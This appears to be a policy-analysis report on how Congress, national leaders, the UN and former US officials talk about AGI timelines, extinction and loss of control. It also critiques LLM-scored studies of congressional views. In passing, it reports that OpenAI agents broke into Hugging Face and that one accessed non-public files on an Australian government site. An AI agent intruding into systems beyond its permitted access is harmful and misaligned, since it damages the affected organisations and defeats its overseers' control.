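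The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* states that the model misunderstood "governance failure" so badly that readers should not rely on the category's apparent prominence. Hung and colleagues still list governance failure among the four most widely mentioned risks, although their published instructions include a note meant to prevent that misunderstanding. They acknowledge that the classifications need more validation and that their method weights a minor bill the same as a major executive order.

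The total number of documents also varies between studies. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) uses 883 documents from the same Georgetown collection, while Hung and colleagues kept 684 after applying their date range and other limits. Thirty-eight documents would be 5.6 percent of the smaller set and 4.3 percent of the larger one.

A written definition identifies provisions about loss of control better than a keyword or a loose category does. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) includes any legal provision about systems that people can't reliably control, correct, interrupt or shut down, that resist oversight, or that repeatedly improve themselves. It excludes provisions that merely cite a new AI system as background. By this test, a rule requiring an off switch would count even if it never used the words "loss of control",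 while a preamble that used the phrase only for rhetorical effect would not.

### One language model collects, another scores

*What Washington Says About AGI*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 16 January 2026, scores individual members of Congress on their views about AI. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, searched the web for each member's public statements on AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored each member on how "AGI-pilled" they were (slang for convinced that AGI is coming and will matter), how much they worried about AI as a risk to humanity, and how far competition with China shaped their views. The author plotted the scores against a measure of each member's political ideology.

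Roughly 20 members were scored as taking AGI seriously, with no obvious difference between the parties. The members most worried about human extinction were mostly Democrats. Both parties talked a great deal about China, and the most conservative members were the most likely to talk only about China. Claude found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members, so they do not appear on any of the plots.

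The share of Congress that takes AGI seriously depends on what happens to those 151.

| Denominator | Members | Share if 20 take AGI seriously |
|---|---|---|
| All voting seats in Congress | 535 | 3.7% |
| Members with substantial quotes | 384 | 5.2% |

The post doesn't give the number of members Claude searched for, so the 384 is based on an assumed total of 535. Counting non-voting delegates or allowing for vacant seats would barely change the percentages. The larger uncertainty is whether members who say nothing about AI resemble the others. Dividing by 535 treats their silence as a lack of belief, while dividing by 384 assumes they would take AGI seriously as often as members who speak about it. Silent members are probably less interested, which favours the lower percentage.

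GPT-4o's scores are less precise than they look. *What Washington Says About AGI* averaged the possible scores, weighted by how likely the model was to give each, so a member received 60 if the model was equally likely to answer 30 or 90. A middling score might therefore reflect either a moderate view or the model's uncertainty. On the China scale, members who never mentioned China and members who thought it irrelevant both scored zero. The author calls the scores noisy and, in reply to a reader, says a more specific scoring method might give much more useful results.

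The quotations seem more reliable than the scores. The author checked every quotation in the post and many others, and found at least one minor mistake.

### Who is really on the list?

The list of "roughly 20" has 21 names: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders. The author gives an illustrative quotation for all but one. A simple test of the list is whether each quotation shows that the member expects AI to match or surpass people, or fears that it could deceive them, escape their control or threaten humanity.

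| Subject of the quotation | Members | Republicans | Democrats | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that matches or surpasses people | Krishnamoorthi, Ricketts, Sherman, Tokuda | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| AI that deceives people, escapes control or threatens humanity | Beyer, Foster, Moran, Sanders, Wasserman Schultz | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Winning a race or war for AI | Crawford, Guthrie, Mace, Westerman | 4 | 0 | 0 |
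| Other harms, or AI's importance in general | Blumenthal, Burlison, Hawley, Lieu, Murphy, Rounds, Slotkin | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| No quotation | Crenshaw | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Nine members have quotations that pass. Ted Lieu should be counted too, because the post elsewhere quotes him saying AI could "destroy the world, literally". That makes ten members, or 1.9 percent of Congress and 2.6 percent of those with substantial quotes.

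Four members on the list have quotations that are only about winning. Rick Crawford, for example, said that the race against China was moving faster than many people think, but someone could say the same about a race to build better drones or cheaper chips. Bruce Westerman added that humankind might have been better off without AI, but he did not say why. GPT-4o, or the author, seems to have counted a belief that AI matters strategically as a belief in AGI.

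All four are Republicans, and without them the list has ten Democrats and six Republicans. The ten members whose statements pass the test are seven Democrats, two Republicans and Sanders. The original list therefore has equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans partly because it counts talk of a race as talk of AGI. The same error could hide a difference between the parties in the plot of all 384 members.

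These numbers are too small to prove such a difference. If each of the nine party members were equally likely to be a Democrat or a Republican, a split at least as uneven as seven to two would happen about one time in six. The finding on extinction has the same weakness. The author describes 14 of the 21 as concerned about safety to some degree: nine Democrats, four Republicans and Sanders. By the same calculation, a split at least as uneven as nine to four would happen about a quarter of the time.

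The other 11 members may well take AGI seriously. Mike Rounds helped run the Senate's closed forum on doomsday scenarios in 2023, and Josh Hawley chaired the "Rogue AI" hearing in September 2026. One printed quotation is a small part of what Claude collected, and a member who fails the test on that one might pass on another.

The list also omits two members who belong on it, Neal Dunn and Ritchie Torres. They were two of the four members who used the term AGI or superintelligence at the June 2025 hearing, and Torres made the strongest claim about superintelligence that day. Two of the three printed quotations that name AGI outright, Krishnamoorthi's and Tokuda's, come from that same hearing.

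The author draws two further conclusions from even less evidence. The first is that members who know the technology fear it, because Bill Foster is a physicist, Lieu has a computer science degree and Don Beyer is studying machine learning. These three examples can't support the conclusion without a count of members who have technical training and aren't worried. The second is that members at both political extremes worry more than moderates. A reader pointed out that most members are far from the centre, so a crowded plot could show that pattern by chance, and the author agreed that it was not rigorous.

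### Why another study found a party divide

In Anusha Mathur's hand-sorted database for NOTUS, most Republicans are positive about AI and most Democrats are critical, with fewer than 15 percent of either party's members taking the opposite side. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that the parties hardly differ, because she classified members largely by whether they wanted more or less regulation, and a Republican can expect AGI soon and still want less regulation.

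Her figures may also understate the divide. Without the dozen or so changes that Democratic offices obtained, she would have rated about 68 percent of her 134 Democrats critical, instead of nearly 60 percent. The higher figure is almost the same as the share of Republicans she rated positive. The only Republican office that asked for a change wanted its member moved from "mixed" to "positive".

Which party holds power may explain part of the gap. Chueri and Törnberg found that governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to present AI as an opportunity for work, even after accounting for ideology, country and year. In 2024, under a Democratic president, a House task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats agreed on 85 recommendations about AI. Republicans have held the White House since January 2025. Representative Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told Mathur that President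 Trump's hands-off approach had "really set things back in Congress".

All three studies collected their material before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July 2026. By September, IAPP was reporting proposals from both parties amid fears that developers were losing control of their most advanced models. Repeating the LessWrong study would cost about $300, and its author has published the code. To be comparable, a new run would need the same instructions and the same two models, because a different model acting as judge could change the number of "AGI-pilled" members even if nothing in Congress had changed.

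## Heads of government and the United Nations on extinction and loss of control

Heads of government rarely speak at length about extreme AI risk. Since 2023 some have repeated experts' warnings about extinction or loss of control, but none of the leaders discussed here has estimated the probability of either. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, is the only one who has named a year when AI would come close to human ability, and the Commission said she based it on statements by technology executives. At the United Nations, most governments that discuss AI risk are talking about weapons, misuse or inequality.

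### Two leaders quote the same warning

Von der Leyen (2023) told the European Parliament on 13 September 2023 that Europe should not underestimate "the very real threats", then read out the whole one-sentence statement on extinction risk that scientists and executives had signed that May (*2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*). She did not say how likely she thought extinction was.

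She used the quotation to argue for policies she already favoured. She urged members to quickly adopt the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed two years before the statement appeared. She also called for a scientific panel on AI like the one on climate change, and announced that start-ups could train their models on Europe's public supercomputers. Someone could support all three policies without having a view on how likely extinction is.

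Six weeks later the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the same sentence at the Royal Society in London. Unlike von der Leyen, he added his own judgement. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), he placed humanity's complete loss of control over AI among "the most unlikely but extreme cases" and linked it to superintelligence. He said that some experts think it will never happen and that people did not need to lose sleep over it "right now". But he argued that leaders should act anyway, because the consequences would be so serious and the developers themselves were warning of them.

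This is a complete argument from a low probability and a very large harm, which politicians seldom make in public. It also suited Sunak, who was to host the first global AI safety summit a week later and needed a danger grave enough to bring governments to Bletchley Park but remote enough not to frighten voters. He promised listeners "peace of mind" three times at the Royal Society and used the phrase again in his opening lines at Bletchley (Sunak 2023, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*).

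He claimed optimism most directly as his own view, saying that in his heart he wanted to give a speech about AI's opportunities. He announced a new institute to test AI models and pointed to £100 million for an AI safety taskforce. But he also promised almost £1 billion for a supercomputer and declined to rush into regulation, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand".

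President Biden came closest to the idea of losing control at the UN General Assembly in September 2023, when he said that people must govern AI and not let it govern them, though this may have been only a figure of speech. A year later he told the Assembly that the next two to ten years would bring more technological change than the previous fifty. He presented this forecast as his own, but it concerned technology in general and he did not mention AGI. The dangers he listed were deepfakes, disinformation, new pathogens and bioweapons, all of which involve people misusing AI.

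### What 28 countries agreed to at Bletchley

Sunak said before the summit that he wanted the first international statement on the nature of AI's risks. The result was the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union endorsed on 1 November 2023. In its strongest sentence, the signatories attributed "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" to the most significant capabilities of the most advanced AI models.

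The word "potential" commits a government to very little, because it fits a chance of one in a million as well as one in three. The signatories also left "catastrophic" undefined, and thresholds used elsewhere range from 1,000 to 10 million deaths. Ministers could have endorsed the sentence whether they had in mind a cyberattack on hospitals or the end of civilisation.

The Bletchley Declaration covers loss of control in a separate sentence, which refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The signatories said they were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. The words "extinction" and "superintelligence", which Sunak had used a week earlier, do not appear. Governments as different as the United States, China, India and Saudi Arabia had to accept the text, so it probably contains only statements that none of them objected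 to. It is still some evidence of what they believed, because a government that considered the risk imaginary could have refused to sign a text that warns of catastrophic harm from AI, deliberate or not.

### A change of tone, or a change of speakers?

Summits after Britain's "AI Safety Summit" moved away from the subject, as their names suggest. France hosted an "AI Action Summit" in February 2025 and India an "AI Impact Summit" in February 2026.

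In Paris, US Vice President JD Vance said that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". About 60 countries signed a closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which contained little about catastrophe. The United States and Britain declined to sign, apparently for different reasons. Vance used his speech to attack excessive regulation, whereas the British government complained that the text did not go far enough on the harder questions of national security, so its refusal was not a turn against safety.

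Most of the change in tone came from new people. Between Bletchley and Paris, Donald Trump had replaced Biden, Keir Starmer had replaced Sunak, and a French president seeking AI investment had taken over as host, so the tone could change without any of them changing his mind. Vance's remarks don't show that he thought AI was safe, because he was arguing about which policy would let America win.

Von der Leyen is more useful here, because she held the same office throughout.

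### "Already next year"

In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, delivered on 20 May 2025, von der Leyen (2025) made the boldest statement about timing by any leader in these records. She said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought" AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. She added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

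Von der Leyen used the forecast to argue for a more flexible EU budget. Member states and the Parliament fix about 90 percent of the budget in advance, and she wanted the next one to leave more room for change. She cited AI as an example of why nobody can predict innovation over a seven-year budget, then made the same point about floods and heatwaves. A later forecast date would have supported her argument nearly as well.

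The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, filed a freedom of information request asking the Commission for the basis of von der Leyen's remark. *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025) reports that the Commission produced statements by three chief executives: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to AI developers. *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) reports that more than 70 scientists signed a letter in November 2025 asking von der Leyen to withdraw the remark, and that the number had passed 200 a week later. Shrishak works for the Irish Council, so the information request, the letter and the article come from largely the same people.

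The signatories argued that the executives' claims were tied to their "financial imperatives and not rigorous science". They feared that officials who repeated such claims would inflate an investment bubble and regulate the companies less well. Their objection to the evidence is sound, since the Commission could have asked scientists with no financial stake, though the executives could still be right. Shrishak and Birhane also ask policymakers to stop using the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence", on the grounds that the discourse about them is unscientific. Someone could agree that the executives were poor sources without agreeing that policymakers should drop the terms.

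The Commission's answer gave up most of the original claim. According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a spokesperson told reporters that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI next year, only saying that progress was "moving faster than older forecasts suggested". The spokesperson could point to the word "approach", because a system can approach human reasoning without reaching it. For the same reason, nobody can now say whether the forecast came true in 2026.

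In spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel still gave 2050 as the date for AGI, assuming it arrives this century. The forecast used a demanding definition of AGI.

It is unclear what von der Leyen herself expected, because "we" could mean the Commission or people in general, and the records the Commission released concern the sources for the line, not her opinion. The remark does show that officials thought the claim safe enough for a budget speech, and it wasn't the only such lapse. Shrishak and Birhane quote a Commission plan that forecasts a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence" with the next generation of models, and a German minister, Karsten Wildberger, who said that machines now surpass human intelligence. Wildberger was arguing for Europe's digital independence, and he too cited Huang.

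Altman and Amodei signed the 2023 statement that von der Leyen and Sunak quoted, and von der Leyen's remark about 2026 drew on their forecasts. They were also among the witnesses when the Security Council discussed loss of control in September 2026. As in Congress, these are not three independent signs of concern, because the same people were sources for all three.

### Weapons and inequality at the Security Council

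Britain convened the Security Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023. ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* reports that the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, said AI would alter every aspect of human life, while the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the meeting that AI's own creators had warned of potentially catastrophic and existential risks. Because the Biden administration had warned the Council about repression, its successor did not abandon a position on extinction there.

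South Korea chaired another debate on 24 September 2025. Yoshua Bengio told members that AI could surpass people in most cognitive tasks within five to ten years, and he named loss of human control among the risks. Few delegations discussed this. The table sorts the 20 delegations other than China's that appear in the United Nations' summary, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, by the main point reported for each. The summary is selective, so some speakers may have said more.

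| Main point reported | Delegations |
|---|---|
| AI itself might turn on people | South Korea |
| War, weapons, cyberattacks or misuse | Denmark, Greece, Netherlands, Pakistan, Poland, Portugal, Slovenia, Yemen |
| Inequality, jobs or the power of a few countries and firms | Algeria, Guyana, Russia, Sierra Leone, Somalia |
| International rules in general | Kyrgyzstan, Panama |
| AI's power or benefits in general | Fiji, France, United Kingdom |
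| Existential risk is a distraction | United States |

South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, repeated Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of today's AI to a cute tiger cub. Lee said the cub might grow into a predator that devours us or into a beloved companion, and did not say which he expected. He was chairing the meeting, so he may have chosen the comparison partly because it was vivid.

The American delegate, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science office, took the opposite view. He called "ideological fixations" on social equity, climate catastrophism and "so-called 'existential risks'" a danger to progress. This is one of the few outright dismissals of the subject by any government, and Kratsios was stating his administration's policy.

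"Control" can mean different things in these debates, and the following three remarks concern weapons, not an AI system that escapes its makers. Portugal's president wanted human control at the heart of the use of force, meaning that a person should decide when to fire. Yemen's vice-president feared an escalation that "we might not be able to control", but he meant terrorists with drones and missiles. Guterres said that humanity's fate "cannot be left to an algorithm" just before he repeated his call for a ban on autonomous weapons.

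The African speakers had different concerns. Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism", and Algeria's foreign minister said that Africa has 18 percent of the world's people but 1 percent of its data storage and processing capacity. Sierra Leone's foreign minister recalled what gunpowder and the technology of the slave trade had done to the continent. These fears of catastrophe have a historical basis, but they are about power held by other people, not by AI.

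### September 2026, with the executives in the room

On 23 September 2026 France, as president of the Security Council, called a meeting on the most advanced AI models. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that on the day of the meeting Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had also got into a government health statistics site in June and accessed non-public files. Albanese was reporting an incident, which does not show that he holds any view on superintelligence.

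Guests raised loss of control directly with the delegations. Amodei named it and misuse as the two main risks, and said that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). Altman said "we could lose control of the future to AI", according to Zee News' *'Too powerful, too intimidating'*. Bengio called the dangers real and imminent. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, was the least inclined to talk about losing control of AI, although his was the only guest's company that AI agents had attacked. He told the Council that the biggest risk was the gap between the few who have powerful AI and everyone else, and he criticised "sci-fi imagery" and stories based on fear.

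The governments' replies varied.

- The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired, said that AI's abilities must grow no faster than people's capacity to understand, evaluate and control the risks, according to Xinhua's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026), a Chinese report on the meeting. France justified the meeting mainly by arguing that AI spreads dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise. That is a risk of misuse, and it fits the Council's remit of peace and security more easily than a runaway machine does.
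- Britain's foreign secretary said of the technology's founders that "we cannot ignore them", because "they are right". The text in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions "disaster" but not loss of control or extinction. The risks he named ranged from jobs and child protection to biosecurity. He also announced that AI would be central to Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027.
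- Russia's deputy ambassador said that reducing risk begins with ensuring human control over what AI does. In the same sentence he said that each state should decide on those controls for itself. He named the danger, but his point was about sovereignty.
- The Democratic Republic of the Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, said that developing countries must not be "mere users" of technologies and rules that others design, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026).
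- Kratsios, again speaking for the United States, said that fast progress was no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structures", dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports.

China's ambassador also spoke, and the question of what Chinese officials believe needs other evidence than a UN speech.

The British statement comes closest to endorsing the warnings, but the minister avoided repeating them. Amodei had just said that humanity might be at risk. The minister replied "they are right" and then spoke of testing, transparency and cyber defences. The minister may have accepted Amodei's claim, or only that companies can't police themselves. Delegations usually write their speeches beforehand, so we can infer little from their failure to answer Altman and Amodei directly.

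Kratsios told the Council, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand". Sunak had said almost the same thing about writing laws in a 2023 speech, then proposed a government institute to find out what the models could do and an international panel to study them. Kratsios concluded that the UN should share good practice and not regulate. Uncertainty about AI's abilities can support either policy, depending on whether the speaker worries more about the technology or about its regulators.

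AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at that month's General Assembly debate, compared with five delegations four years earlier. As in parliamentary records, a mention of AI is not necessarily a warning about it. Khalilur Rahman of Bangladesh, who presided over the debate, said that many speakers had asked who designs AI, who benefits, who bears the risks and who answers for the harm.

### Guterres and the three threats

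Guterres has discussed AI at the Security Council in most years since 2023, and his emphasis depends on the audience. Shortly before the 2026 General Assembly, he named runaway AI as one of "three existential threats", along with the climate crisis and growing inequality. In 2023 he had attributed the claim that AI is an existential threat to AI's creators, but this time he made it himself. He was using "existential" loosely, though, since inequality will not end the human species. He told the Assembly that AI and climate were "chapters of the same story, the story of power".

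Two months later, on 24 November, he addressed a Council debate on conflict resolution and listed three risks that unregulated AI poses to peace. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) gives the first two as AI on the battlefield and the spread of falsehoods. The third, according to Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons*, was an "uncontrolled race" for AI between companies and between states. He did not include runaway AI, but he did call for common baselines and independent oversight for the most advanced systems, and he said linking AI to the command of nuclear weapons was "a recipe for catastrophe".

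Guterres may have left runaway AI out because the debate was about wars between people. India's ambassador, speaking in the same debate, discussed only human oversight of weapons and misuse by terrorists, according to The Asian Age's *India Calls for Human Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts*. Guterres also has an institutional interest, because a danger that crosses every border is the best argument for UN bodies such as the scientific panel and the global dialogue on AI, both of which he recommended in November. His statements are good evidence that he wants global rules, but weaker evidence of how likely he thinks AI is to escape control.

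### Trump's autumn

President Trump's statements in September and October 2026 are hard to reconcile if each one reflects what he believes about risk. In mid-September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Axios, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*, 2026). He has also called the risks a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", according to the Straits Times.

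On 22 September he told the General Assembly that the people who once predicted death from global warming were "now saying that AI is going to kill us all". He refused to "stifle growth" of something he said would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution. But he said the government would watch AI closely through the Justice Department, as Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports.

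The comparison with climate change is meant to show that alarmists have been wrong before. It misdescribes who is worried about AI, because the best-known warnings come from scientists in the field and the heads of the companies that build it. A week later, on 29 September, Trump signed an accord with six of those companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence commits the companies that signed it to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary and no court could enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, and on the same day he vowed never to "stifle" AI. By 4 October he had put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super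 Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). In late September, his administration agreed with China to set up a channel for AI incidents.

These names don't show when he expects superintelligence to arrive. On 22 September Trump announced "superintelligence" as the official American term for AI, according to RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*, a Polish report. That is why Kratsios could tell the Council the next day that the United States led the world in "frontier superintelligence", a technology that most experts think does not yet exist. Counts of the word in federal documents will surge after the announcement because the official vocabulary changed. The change may also make real warnings harder to find, because an official who fears a machine far more capable than people will now use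 the same word as one describing a chatbot.

Trump's positions look more consistent when sorted by who would hold power. He rejected a "globalist scheme" and anything that would slow American companies down, but he accepted supervision by his own Justice Department, an accord signed at the White House and a force under his own appointee. A president who thought the risks were purely a hoax would have little need for these except for political reasons, which Trump had. He signed the accord five weeks before congressional elections, and an exit poll later showed that most voters were wary of AI. The accord was unenforceable, which made it an easy way to respond to their concerns.

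The remark about a strong and smart president may mean that he thinks the danger is real, since a guardrail implies a danger, and that he is the right person to handle it. It may also be a boast. Creating the Super Intelligence Force is probably the best evidence from that autumn that he takes some risk seriously, because it gives an official a job in which failure would be visible. It doesn't show which risk he has in mind. Clayton, a lawyer who once chaired the US securities regulator, would be a natural choice to check auditors and board committees, but a less obvious one to stop an AI that had escaped its makers' control.

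## Serving and former officials on how seriously governments took near-term AGI

Former officials have said more about AGI than serving ones, and a few have given dates. In 2025 two advisers to President Biden and one to President Trump each said that very powerful AI could arrive by 2030, though none promised AGI in the strict sense. Their accounts suggest that a few specialists in the Biden White House thought something close to AGI was likely soon, that the national security adviser above them thought it possible, and that nobody planned much for it. All three had a record to defend, and outsiders can check only part of what they remember against documents from the time.

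### In office

With three days left as Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan phoned Axios reporters to warn that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe and whether China or America came out ahead (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2025). His timeline was for decisions, and he did not say when he expected AGI. He also said, "I personally am not an AI doomer." The dangers he named were the spread of lethal weapons, lost jobs and a flood of misinformation, none of which requires AI to escape control.

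The call is useful because Sullivan made it before he could know what would happen under Trump. But with three days left in office, he no longer had to protect future negotiations and may already have been thinking about how people would remember him. His remarks are therefore closer to a former official's interview than to a mid-term speech.

The same article is blunter about Sullivan's colleagues. It reports that Biden's senior officials came back to China in every background conversation (one in which the reporters may not name the speaker). They wanted to keep China from getting powerful AI first, and "nothing else matters, they basically said". The word "basically" shows that this is the reporters' summary, but it suggests that the people around Sullivan talked more about who would have powerful AI than about when it would come or whether anyone could control it.

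Trump's officials began by playing down the danger. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes Vice President JD Vance's Paris speech of February 2025 as typical of a view then common among them, that people greatly overstated fears about what AI could do. David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser, spoke of a "doomer industrial complex". Platformer reports that a new frontier model later made officials reconsider. (Its writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.)

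By June 2026 officials were quarrelling over how fast to respond. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his allies thought the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had not shown enough urgency, while Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved. The quarrel deepened after a dispute with Anthropic. Both men could have seen a new model as urgent without expecting AGI, and the quarrel may have been mostly about who had authority.

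Serving officials seldom refuse to give a date for AGI, because few people ask them in a setting where they have to answer. Vance and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, made their best-known remarks on AI safety in speeches rather than sworn testimony. British ministers have come closest to refusing, as when Lord Leong answered peers in January 2026 without giving a date of his own. Ursula von der Leyen's forecast caused trouble for the European Commission, which gives other leaders a good reason to stay vague.

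### Dates for something short of AGI

The three former officials spoke at length on podcasts in 2025. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, appeared in March on The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025). Sullivan talked to The Cognitive Revolution that summer. Dean Ball, who had just left Trump's Office of Science and Technology Policy after four months, appeared on The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*.

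| Former official | What could come soon | When | How sure | AGI in the strict sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan | Systems that do at least key parts of demanding mental jobs | By January 2029 | "Quite likely" | Unsure about the next four years |
| Sullivan | "Transformative, powerful AI" | The next couple of years | "Distinctly possible" | Not certain even by 2030 |
| Ball | A "Cognitive Boeing" 737 | 2027 to 2030 | "High conviction" | Perhaps not especially close |

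Buchanan used the usual definition of AGI and said he was not sure "we'll quite see that" in the next four years or so. He did expect "something like that", with remarkable breadth and, in some cases, more than human ability. The episode's title therefore overstates his view. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* comes closer by describing him as believing that transformative AI is likely before the end of the decade.

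Ball made a similar distinction by comparing a bird with an airliner. A bird can land gracefully on a chosen branch using little energy, whereas an airliner burns fuel and needs a runway but is still enormously useful. He expected companies to build AI like the airliner soon. True AGI would need a human's flexibility and ability to learn from few examples, and he did not know that anyone was close to that.

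Buchanan's date sounds several years earlier than the median in the Institute for Security and Technology's 2026 survey, but he set a lower bar, so he and the median respondent might not disagree.

"Distinctly possible" is the hardest of the three phrases to interpret, because it could mean a 10 percent chance or a 40 percent chance. Sullivan explained that very smart people had told him AI was coming fast and others had told him it might take a long time. He therefore adopted near-term AGI as a "planning assumption", meaning that policy should allow for it. Later, on the television program Amanpour and Company, he discussed an article he had written with Tal Feldman that sets out eight scenarios for competing with China over AI, including one in which AGI arrives. The host, Walter Isaacson, suggested that this one might be the most likely. Listing eight scenarios avoids choosing one, which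 fits what Sullivan had said the previous summer.

### What the Biden White House prepared

In the summer of 2020, before he entered government, Buchanan argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States should stop worrying about data and concentrate on computing power. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview from late 2025, he recalls that he and a few colleagues arrived at the White House in 2021 believing the same thing but unable to prove it, while others were dealing with Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine. The first controls on selling advanced chips to China followed in October 2022.

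The article and the controls support Buchanan's claim that a small group saw early how much computing power would matter, but they don't show that the group expected AGI. He says the controls "don't need AGI assumptions" and that officials justified them by pointing to nuclear weapons and code-breaking, so a colleague who dismissed AGI could still have supported them.

The administration did less about AGI-like systems. The closest it came to regulation was requiring the top few laboratories to share their safety test results, and some chief executives told officials that complying took one employee a day. The AI Safety Institute tested models for cyber, biological and accident risks, but only when companies agreed. Officials also met Chinese counterparts in Geneva to discuss AI safety, and Buchanan says agencies probably hired more than a thousand people in 2023 and 2024 to improve the government's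 understanding of AI.

The biggest gap in the White House's planning was on jobs. Klein told Buchanan that AI might be the most disruptive thing ever to hit the labour market and asked what the White House had planned. Buchanan said officials had talked to economists, but any serious measure needed Congress, and that was "not in the cards at all", so the work was "more of an intellectual exercise" than a policy one. He also said officials knew the problem would not arrive during the president's term.

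That last explanation is weaker than it seems. Biden was running for re-election until July 2024, and Buchanan told Klein that such systems were likely to arrive during what would have been Biden's second term, ending in January 2029. Officials who believed this in 2023 had good reason to expect to deal with the result themselves. Either they were less sure then than Buchanan was in March 2025, or they were too busy. Buchanan's remark that the trend was "even clearer now" than in 2023 and 2024 is some evidence that they were less sure.

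Ball's account of a different White House supports the second. He told The Cognitive Revolution that newcomers should arrive with their policy ideas already worked out because "you don't have time to think". In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, he said the chief of staff's horizon was about ten days and anything later was "impossibly far away". On that horizon, an event four years away with an uncertain date would lose out to a visiting delegation.

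### Did they believe it and fail to act?

Klein told Buchanan that people say the most transformative technology in history is two or three years away, but that "things get a little hazy" when he asks what to do about it. Buchanan replied that an official must understand an action before taking it, and that it is "entirely intellectually consistent" to conclude from the trend lines that AGI is coming without having a "14-point plan" for 2027.

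Readers on the forum LessWrong debated this answer in a thread called *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*. One argued that the government's inaction showed it did not believe AGI was coming, because anyone who understood what the companies say they are building would immediately try to nationalise or ban it. That reader was sceptical about AGI but thought even a 10 percent chance of superintelligence by 2028 justified drastic action. Another objected that "the government" is too large and incoherent to know such a thing, though some individuals and teams in it surely do.

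The first reader's argument assumes that believers can act, but Buchanan's experience with the chip controls shows why they often can't. His group had worked out the theory by 2019 or 2020 and had Sullivan's support, yet the controls took until late 2022. He remembers someone telling him in a meeting, "that's great, Professor Buchanan, you've worked out the theory," but that this was practice. The president could impose those controls without a new law, whereas a ban on building AGI would have needed far more agreement, including from people who had not accepted the premise.

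How seriously governments took near-term AGI depends on which officials believed it was coming. Buchanan told Klein that what he called extraordinarily capable systems were "quite likely" within four years. Sullivan, who had to weigh AI against two wars and everything else, thought them possible. Neither gave a number, and the statements don't contradict each other, but a president hears something quite different when an adviser says "likely" than when one says "possible". Most probably, some officials believed AGI was near but lacked the power to do much, while those with more power hedged.

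Sullivan's comments on loss of control support this. He sorted AI's effects into security, economics, society and existential questions, and called the last "too imponderable at the moment". When the host said he took those questions more seriously, Sullivan insisted that he took them seriously too and spent part of his time worrying about an intelligence explosion. He argued that solving nearer problems such as cyberattacks would build "muscles" for the larger ones. That may be right, but only if the larger problems arrive later, as the host pointed out.

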